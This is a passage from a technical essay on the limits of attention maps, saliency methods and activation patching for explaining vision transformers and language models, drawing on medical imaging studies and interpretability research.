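| Swin | New manufacturer | 36% | 36% |
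| ResNet-50 | Same manufacturers | 53% | 53% |
| ResNet-50 | New manufacturer | 43% | 37% |

Swin's accuracy did not change when it was retrained on cropped X-rays, so it does not need the rulers and bands to reach that accuracy. This does not prove that the model trained on whole X-rays made no use of them, since the retrained model could have learned to use other evidence. Cropping also enlarges the vertebrae, because the software scales the cropped region up to 512 by 512 pixels, and a gain from the sharper vertebrae could have hidden a loss from the missing rulers.

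The results for the new manufacturer are even less informative about Swin. In that test set, 70 of the 200 X-rays show stage 4, so a model that always chose stage 4 would be right 35% of the time. Swin's accuracy was hardly better, at 36%, so cropping had little room to lower it.

ResNet-50 lost six points of accuracy on the new manufacturer's X-rays, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that context outside the neck may contribute to its predictions. That context could be the teeth rather than a ruler, because teeth develop as a child grows and could serve as a proxy for the stage of the vertebrae. The loss could also be due to chance, since it amounts to 12 of the 200 images and accuracy on whole X-rays varied by about five points between seeds.

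Even if the model used the rulers, they might not be a shortcut. A ruler could help a model identify the manufacturer, which would be useful if the manufacturers' patients differed in age. This cue would not help in the test set from the fourth manufacturer, because every image there comes from the same type of machine. But a ruler also shows the scale of the image, and a model could use it to work out the true size of the vertebrae, in which case the ruler would act like a suppressor variable.

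Researchers could separate the effect of the rulers from that of the teeth and the enlargement by painting over the rulers in the test images, leaving the trained model and the rest of each X-ray unchanged. If this changed the predictions more than painting over an equal area of empty background, the model would be using the rulers. Without such a test, the maps are reason to suspect a shortcut but do not confirm one.

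### Maps that fall on the object

A map that falls on the object needs checking too. Durand de Gevigney, Nicastro and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fusion and Transfer Learning for the Detection of Degenerative Parkinsonisms*, compared rollout with occlusion. Parkinson's disease destroys nerve cells that supply dopamine to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and dopamine-transporter SPECT scans show this as a loss of signal there.

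The researchers used a three-dimensional ViT for the scan and a small network for the patient's age and measurements of the striatum. A second transformer merged the two to detect Parkinson's and related diseases. The model's AUC ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 on three data sets. The researchers made rollout maps from the ViT's attention and occlusion maps from changes in the final prediction. In the examples shown, both maps generally highlighted the striatum, especially the putamen, where the loss of signal usually appears first.

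Before training, the researchers had cropped the scans to a block of 96 by 96 by 64 millimetres around the striatum, so the rollout maps could not highlight anything outside that block. Each of the ViT's 256 patches also spanned the block's full depth, so the maps could not show how deep the relevant tissue lay.

Occlusion strengthens the case, because covering the striatum changes the model's prediction. The striatum also contains enough information for the task. On the largest data set, a simple statistical model that used only age and four measurements of striatal signal had an AUC of 0.98, about the same as a ViT that used only the scan. Rollout and occlusion thus agree with each other and with other evidence about the disease.

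Attention rollout and occlusion gave different maps for a poor-quality scan. Durand de Gevigney and colleagues judged the occlusion map more robust, although the image quality limited both. The maps may differ because rollout covers only the ViT, while occlusion measures the effect on the whole model, including the part that uses the measurements. The occlusion map is more relevant for deciding what the prediction depended on. One scan is not enough to tell how often rollout fails on poor images.

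Li, Correia and Ung (2026), in *Multi-Channel Postoperative MRI and Deep Transfer Learning to Distinguish Glioblastoma Recurrence*, found well-placed maps even for models that had learned nothing useful. They studied 164 MRI scans of 124 patients who had been treated for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They trained separate convolutional networks of the same design to answer four questions.

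One network distinguished a returning tumour from the after-effects of treatment very well, with an AUC of 0.94. The network that predicted MGMT methylation, a chemical change in the tumour's DNA, had an AUC of 0.53, and the one that predicted death within 18 months had an AUC of 0.51, neither distinguishable from guessing. Yet the Grad-CAM maps of these two networks, like those of the first, fell on the tumour and the tissue around it.

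As in the SPECT study, the images were crops centred on the object, which made such maps likely. The maps could still be faithful, but they are not evidence that the tumour contains the information needed to classify it. Li and colleagues likewise note that plausible maps do not guarantee that a model can tell the classes apart.

The fourth network had a different problem. It predicted whether a patient received radiotherapy, with an AUC of 0.66, and the researchers had intended this prediction to address treatment planning. But 119 of the 121 scans with a recorded radiotherapy date were taken after the treatment. Li and colleagues conclude that the network could detect past radiotherapy but could not determine whether a patient should receive it. Because radiotherapy changes the tumour and the tissue around it, a map of this network could lie exactly on the tumour without revealing the problem.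 The researchers found it by checking the dates in the patients' records.

### How often an off-object map is a true alarm

Case reports can establish that models use cues outside the object and that researchers can use a map to find them. They cannot show how often an off-object map indicates a real problem, because that also depends on how often models without a shortcut produce off-object maps.

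Suppose that 20 of 100 medical models rely on a shortcut outside the object, and that 18 of these have an attention map that falls outside it. If 40 of the other 80 models also have such a map, only 18 of the 58 models with off-object maps (31%) rely on a shortcut. If just 8 of the other models do, the share is 18 of 26 (69%). A case report adds one example to the 18 but doesn't show how often models that don't rely on a shortcut have off-object maps.

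There could be many false alarms, since Nishankar and colleagues found in their benchmark that much of the maps' weight fell outside the object even in ordinary photographs. The published cases are also a biased sample, because a shortcut in a well-known data set makes a more interesting paper than a strange map that turned out to mean nothing. Researchers have less reason to investigate maps that look right, so shortcuts inside the object, like the traces of radiotherapy, are easier to miss.

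To estimate how reliably a map that falls outside the object indicates a shortcut, researchers would have to train many models with and without a known shortcut and compare their maps. Clark and colleagues did this on a small scale with watermarks. The maps highlighted the watermark in every group of networks, so they were almost useless for detecting the shortcut. The networks were convolutional, and the result may not hold for rollout or for medical scans. The same design would work for both. For example, a ruler could appear mostly on the X-rays of one growth stage in some training sets and equally often at every stage in others.

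## Changing attention and switching off heads: what a map says about mechanisms

Researchers use attention maps to support claims of very different strength. Suppose that a chest X-ray has a hospital's name printed in one corner, and that this corner is bright on the map:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A head attends to the corner | The attention weights |
| Dependence | The diagnosis depends on the text in the corner | A change in the diagnosis after someone erases the text, larger than after a similar edit elsewhere |
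| Mechanism | The head recognises the hospital, which raises the score for pneumonia | Experiments on the head itself, and an account of it that holds for new images |

A last-layer attention map is direct evidence about attention. Rollout is less direct because it averages the heads and multiplies the attention matrices across layers. Removal tests examine whether the model's output depends on what was removed.

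Claims about mechanism need the most evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, requires four results together. Copying a component's activity into another run should restore the behaviour, and switching the component off should destroy it. A simpler substitute should preserve the behaviour, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

### Different attention, same prediction

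The best-known dispute over whether attention reveals dependence is about text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer averages the hidden states, and a classifier uses the average to decide, for example, whether a film review is positive.

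If attention shows which words matter, it should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention, by gradients and by how much the output changed when they left a word out, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Depending on the data set and class, attention had an average correlation of 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and 0.05 to 0.44 with leaving words out. The other two measures agreed better with each other on all but one data set.

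In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the problem, because the hidden state for one word can contain information about any other word. A token in a ViT can also contain information about any other token.

In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. One network gave a negative review a score of 0.01, where 1 means positive, and attended mostly to the word "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals without changing the output by more than 0.01. For this review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead. They found very different weights for many other texts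 too, though rarely for hospital notes that the network had classified as showing diabetes, where a few words were decisive.

This can happen if every hidden state already encodes "negative", because any weighted average of them then encodes it too. The attention weights make no difference in that case, but the word "waste" may still matter, because deleting it would change the hidden states. The experiment therefore shows that the attention map alone does not explain the output, but leaves open whether the highlighted word is important.

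Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to how the attention weights were changed. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all, by training networks with equal weights on every word. On two news data sets this cost less than 0.01 in F1, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect, so they dropped both. They then gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that saw each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help it. The table shows F1 scores:

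| Data set | Recurrent network, learned weights | Recurrent network, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, learned weights | Simple model, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

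The learned weights helped the simple model on all four data sets. The adversarial weights came from complete networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained to imitate the original network's outputs while attending as differently as possible. These weights worked much less well in the simple model on three of the data sets. On the anaemia data they worked just as well as the learned weights, but there they also differed less from the original weights.

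The adversarial networks support Jain and Wallace. On each of the four data sets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found a network with clearly different attention but about the same F1 score as the original. On IMDb, the adversarial network scored 0.906. They concede that this should worry anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation in the attention weights.

The learned weights are therefore not arbitrary, since they pick out words that help predict the label, but this does not show that the original network depended on those words. The weights also come from a network that processed the whole text, so they might carry some information about its prediction into the simple model. The dispute is a reason for caution about ViTs, but it does not establish a result for them, because both studies used networks with a single attention layer and tested no images.

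### What the impossibility theorems cover

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why researchers should use attention to find the important inputs when saliency methods exist for that purpose. But some of the most popular saliency methods have a provable weakness. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

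An example with a single input x shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the case to be explained be x = 1. Completeness then fixes the score of x at f(1) − f(0). Consider two models:

- Model f is f(x) = x.
- Model g rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1.

Both models get a score of 1. But if x increases from 1 to 1.1, the output of f rises to 1.1, while the output of g falls to 0.9, assuming its line continues. A user cannot tell from the score whether raising x would raise or lower the output, because the score depends on what the model does far from the input in question.

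Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as "the output depends on this pixel" and "it does not", and has only the attribution scores. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the dependence when it exists, and specificity is the probability of reporting none when there is none. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, any rule based on the scores satisfies

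specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit. The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so the scores could still be useful for the networks that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks per data set. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing. On simple tables of data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better, but on images all five methods were comparable to guessing. The image test covered only single pixels, so it does not rule out better results for larger regions.

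The theorems do not cover attention rollout because the method does not satisfy completeness. Its scores add up to 1 whatever the model's output is. Rollout's map alone still cannot establish what the output depends on, because rollout does not use the final classifier.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit on ranking correlated inputs by importance. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, one good model may rely more on the first and another equally good model more on the second. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and order every pair of inputs. Neighbouring patches of a brain scan are strongly correlated, so maps from retrained models may differ even if each map is faithful to its own model.

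Despite both results, it is still possible to learn what a model depends on. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then changing the input and running the model many times. For the X-ray with the hospital's name, that means erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

### Changing activity inside the model

Changing the picture shows what the output depends on, but not which part of the model is responsible. For that, researchers use activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some of a model's internal activity with activity saved from a run on another input. With scans, it would work like this:

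1. Run the model on a scan with a tumour and save the activity of every head.
2. Run it on a similar scan without the tumour.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one head's activity with its saved activity from the first.
4. Check how far the output moves towards "tumour".

Researchers can also simply switch a head off, which they call ablation. The two experiments can give opposite answers. Imagine two models, each with two heads that detect tumours. One model answers "tumour" if either head is active, and the other only if both are:

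| Experiment on one head | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch it off on a tumour scan | No change | "Tumour" disappears |
| Patch it into a healthy scan | "Tumour" appears | No change |

Ablation misses both heads in the first model, and patching misses both in the second. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that this is a general problem, because a component's patching score includes interaction effects that depend on the state of other components. In a well-studied circuit of the language model GPT-2, patching missed some components for this reason and overstated the importance of others.

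*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used patching on a ViT that counts objects, with one image of a small square and a rectangle and another of only the square. Copying the rectangle's token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying the square's token from the one-object run into the two-object run changed the answer from 2 to 1. The square was in both images, so by the middle layers its token must have held information about more than the square.

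This is direct evidence that information moves between tokens and that the model uses it at its new location. A middle-layer attention map that was bright on the square would not show that the model was using only the square.

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, blocked attention between tokens in a ViT with 32-pixel patches. To measure the effect, they applied the model's final classifier, normally used only on the class token, to its patch tokens. In the last layer, the correct class scored highest for 60.7% of the patch tokens. When they cut all attention between different patches, the share fell to 0.12%, about chance for 1,000 classes. Cutting the attention from the patches to the class token made no difference. The patches therefore need information from one another to represent the class, though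 removing so much attention at once may also have disrupted the model in other ways.

With the whole image present, the correct class also ranked first for 56.2% of background tokens. This fell to 38.7% when Vilas and colleagues removed the object's tokens from the input. Some of the class information in the background tokens apparently came from the object, and some from the background itself, such as an animal's usual surroundings. The shape of the gap left by the object could also have revealed the class. A bright background patch on the map can therefore reflect both information moved from the object and real context.

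### An attention head drawn to text on chest X-rays

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for a head responsible for a shortcut. They took a ViT-B/16 pretrained on photographs and ran it on 200 chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection, many of them stamped with text. For each of the model's 144 heads, they measured how concentrated the class token's attention was and how far away the attended patches were.

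On the first X-ray examined, head 10 in layer 8 put 34.6% of its attention on one patch, which contained text in the top left corner. This compares with 12.4% for the next most concentrated head and 0.5% for even attention. The 34.6% figure is for this X-ray alone, so it doesn't represent the whole set.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi classed an image as "spurious" if the head's average attention per patch was more than twice as high in the top left corner as in the centre, where the lungs are. Of the 200 images, 123 (62%) met this criterion. In these images, about 15% of the head's attention fell on the nine corner patches, compared with the 4.6% they would receive if attention were spread evenly.

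The researchers divided the images into spurious and other groups by the ratio of corner to lung attention, so the groups could not overlap on that ratio. The study stresses this lack of overlap and the difference in average ratio, 57.5 in the spurious images and 0.77 in the others, but the tiny p-value for the difference is not evidence of anything further.

In the next experiment, the researchers erased the corner of each X-ray with software that fills a region with texture from its surroundings. The head's attention to the corner fell in 158 images. Its attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in the spurious images and stayed about the same in the others (0.99). The corner's content therefore influences where the head attends.

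It is less clear that the head responds to text as such. The corners of the spurious images had higher local contrast, and the researchers conclude that the head is a "corner-contrast detector". They don't report checking which images had text in the corner, and they didn't erase a different corner for comparison. They had also selected the spurious images for an extreme ratio, so almost any edit might have made it less extreme.

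The paper describes its method as activation patching, but these experiments changed the image, not the activity inside the model. The only internal intervention was to switch heads off, in two models that other developers had adapted to diagnose chest X-rays:

| Intervention | Diagnoses changed, spurious images | Diagnoses changed, other images | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head off, five-class model | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
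| One head off, pneumonia model | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| Three heads off, five-class model | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Switching off the head changed few diagnoses, and it changed them no more often in images where the head attended to the corner. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many other components also carry the text's information, so the model can do without these three heads. They write that the result rules out a weak signal.

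The results are consistent with redundancy, as in the example where either of two heads is enough. But they would also occur if the head attended to the corner and the classifiers did not use the information it picked up there. Erasing the text and checking the diagnosis would help separate these explanations, because it removes the information from every head at once. The researchers had already made the edited images, but they report only how the head's attention changed. The study therefore supports a claim about attention, but does not establish whether the diagnosis depends on the text or through what mechanism.

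The same head also favoured the corner in 79% of 200 X-rays from another collection, and the researchers found similar heads in DeiT-Base (88%) and ViT-L/16 (80%). These two models were trained on photographs, so the pattern in them could not have come from linking hospitals with diseases. It more likely comes from a general preference for isolated, high-contrast patches.

The pattern also persisted after further training of all layers on 200 X-rays, with the share of spurious images going from 61.5% to 62.5%. The paper suggests that training may strengthen the shortcut, but the increase is only two images, and the average ratio of corner to lung attention fell. Further training would also do little to change a head that hardly affects the output.

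### Statistical controls from neuroscience

Brain researchers have had similar problems with maps. In 2009, a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found active spots in the salmon's brain. It had tested a huge number of voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models needs the controls that neuroscience adopted after the dead salmon study. In its demonstration, a language model with random weights processed 300 film reviews, and its internal activity was compared with whether each review was positive. Many correlations were nominally significant, although the model had learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on the activity also did better than chance.

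Some of the random model's results are correlations that arose by chance, which a correction for multiple tests would remove. Others arise because even random weights preserve some information about the words in a review, which a classifier can learn to use. Comparing the trained model with a random one, instead of with chance, shows how much training contributed. The randomisation checks for saliency maps follow the same logic.

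The chest X-ray study shows why such controls matter. If researchers test 144 heads at the usual 5% threshold, about seven will pass by chance. Muhumuza and Kalenzi picked the most extreme head instead of using a threshold, but some head is always the most extreme. To show that this one is unusual, they could run the same search on ViTs with random weights and on the other three corners. They also divided the images by a ratio and then tested the difference in that same ratio. Neuroscientists call this a non-independent analysis, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it among the practices that inflated correlations between brain and behaviour.

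A comparison with a random network is an easy test to pass, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. The paper describes a deeper problem, which is that contradictory explanations can fit equally well. With saliency maps, this happens because the observations are compatible with many explanations (underspecification). With interventions, it happens because several pathways in the model are each enough to produce the output (overdetermination). A better statistical test cannot choose between the explanations in either case. For overdetermination, the paper recommends more targeted interventions, such as switching off several heads in different combinations.

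### What attention heads do outside a narrow test

Even a well-controlled experiment on one task can give a misleading picture of an attention head. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool from the AI company Anthropic for studying heads across a broad range of text. They used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models.

Earlier research identified one head that helps the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also links the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Even after finding that the head links the parts of years, the researchers could not predict exactly when it would do so. When they tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit nothing in their earlier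 analysis had suggested.

Another head was known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. It seems, more generally, to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it. The test with multiple-choice questions had revealed one case of this behaviour, whereas the line-width head has several unrelated behaviours. Luger and colleagues are not certain of this account, because they have no description of the head precise enough to test on every example.

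A third head shows how attention can fall on a token that looks irrelevant. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to "a". The later head tends to link places that do not belong together, so it responded to the mismatch between Zambia and Ivory Coast. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries in its place, the median attention was 0.27.

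The word "a" plays the same role here as a bright patch of background in an image. The attention weight is real, but the information stored at the token is what matters, and a reader cannot see it from the word itself. The researchers found this information by writing the attention score as a sum of interactions between learned features at the two tokens. These features are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) had introduced this approach.

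The team also tested the head's preference for mismatches on 185 sentences that each listed four cities of a country and one foreign city. In 98% of the sentences, the head's attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. But many of the head's ordinary examples did not clearly fit this pattern, so Luger and colleagues believe they have found only part of what the head does.

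*HeadVis* describes four obstacles to understanding attention:

- **Unknown basic units.** Researchers study individual heads because they do not yet know what the natural units of attention are.
- **Several jobs in one head.** The line-width head is an example.
- **One job spread over several heads.** Each head might then look meaningless alone. The researchers suspect that this happens but have no confirmed case in a real language model.
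- **Complex single jobs.** A neuron writes its output in one direction, but a head can use many directions at once, so even a head with only one job may be hard to describe.

They also note that they studied one pair of tokens at a time, so they could not detect competition between tokens. For example, a head might attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind only when the first is absent.

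Rollout averages all the heads in a layer, so it combines heads with different functions and cannot separate the functions within a single head. These case studies come from a language model, and functions may not be divided among the heads of a medical ViT in the same way. But they show the risk of naming a head after its behaviour on one kind of image, as with the "annotation-reader" in the chest X-ray study. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a public version of the method covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, which makes it easier to apply to other language models.

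### Learned features and the weaknesses of interventions

Learned features can show what the model recognises at a highlighted place, which a heatmap cannot. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, extracted such features from every layer of three ViTs and labelled 6,600 of them by hand. They also searched for circuits, small sets of connected features that account for a classification. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit began with features for green, continued with features for round shapes and fruit, and ended with one for the apple variety.

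The researchers tested the circuits by keeping the chosen features and setting all the others to their typical values. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the feature circuits preserved 94.1% of the class score in the ordinary ViT, compared with 61.4% for circuits made of single neurons and 30.2% for randomly chosen features. Feature circuits preserved 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP.

The circuits also exposed shortcuts. Many freight cars in ImageNet have graffiti, and the circuit for "freight car" included a graffiti feature. A heatmap would be bright on the side of the car either way, so it could not show whether the model used the graffiti or the car. Kim and colleagues removed one such feature for each of seven classes and tested whether the model could tell images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy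 on ordinary images fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap provides, because removing the feature changed the model's behaviour as predicted. But it does not explain the attention maps. The method averages each feature over all the patches, so the circuits show which features matter but not how information moves between them. Kim and colleagues say the method captures the role of the attention layers only indirectly.

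The links within a circuit are also less certain than its effect on the output. When the researchers removed features in one layer, activity in the circuit's later features fell by an average of 54.5%, compared with 35.6% in random circuits. They had chosen the links by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) notes that this is a first-order approximation, so it can be inaccurate where the model responds nonlinearly.

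Interventions also have weaknesses. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the choice of altered input and how the output was measured could lead to very different conclusions about which components matter. According to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise treating a patching result as evidence that a component contributes under one setup, not as a full account of the model's algorithm.

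Patching can also create the mechanism it seems to discover, because it combines activity from two runs and may put the model in a state that no real input would produce. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that patching can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, though researchers disagree about how common this is. It also cites a proof that a sufficiently flexible method for matching a network's activity to an algorithm can match any network to any algorithm. Learned features need similar caution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the methods used to extract them have found seemingly meaningful features even in transformers with random weights.

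Researchers can check for many of these errors with further experiments. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for patching studies that includes checking that altered inputs look like normal ones, repeating the test with other inputs and measures, and looking for redundant components. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* uses cases where the correct answer is known to test methods for detecting misleading interventions, much as Siegel and colleagues did for saliency maps of the brain.
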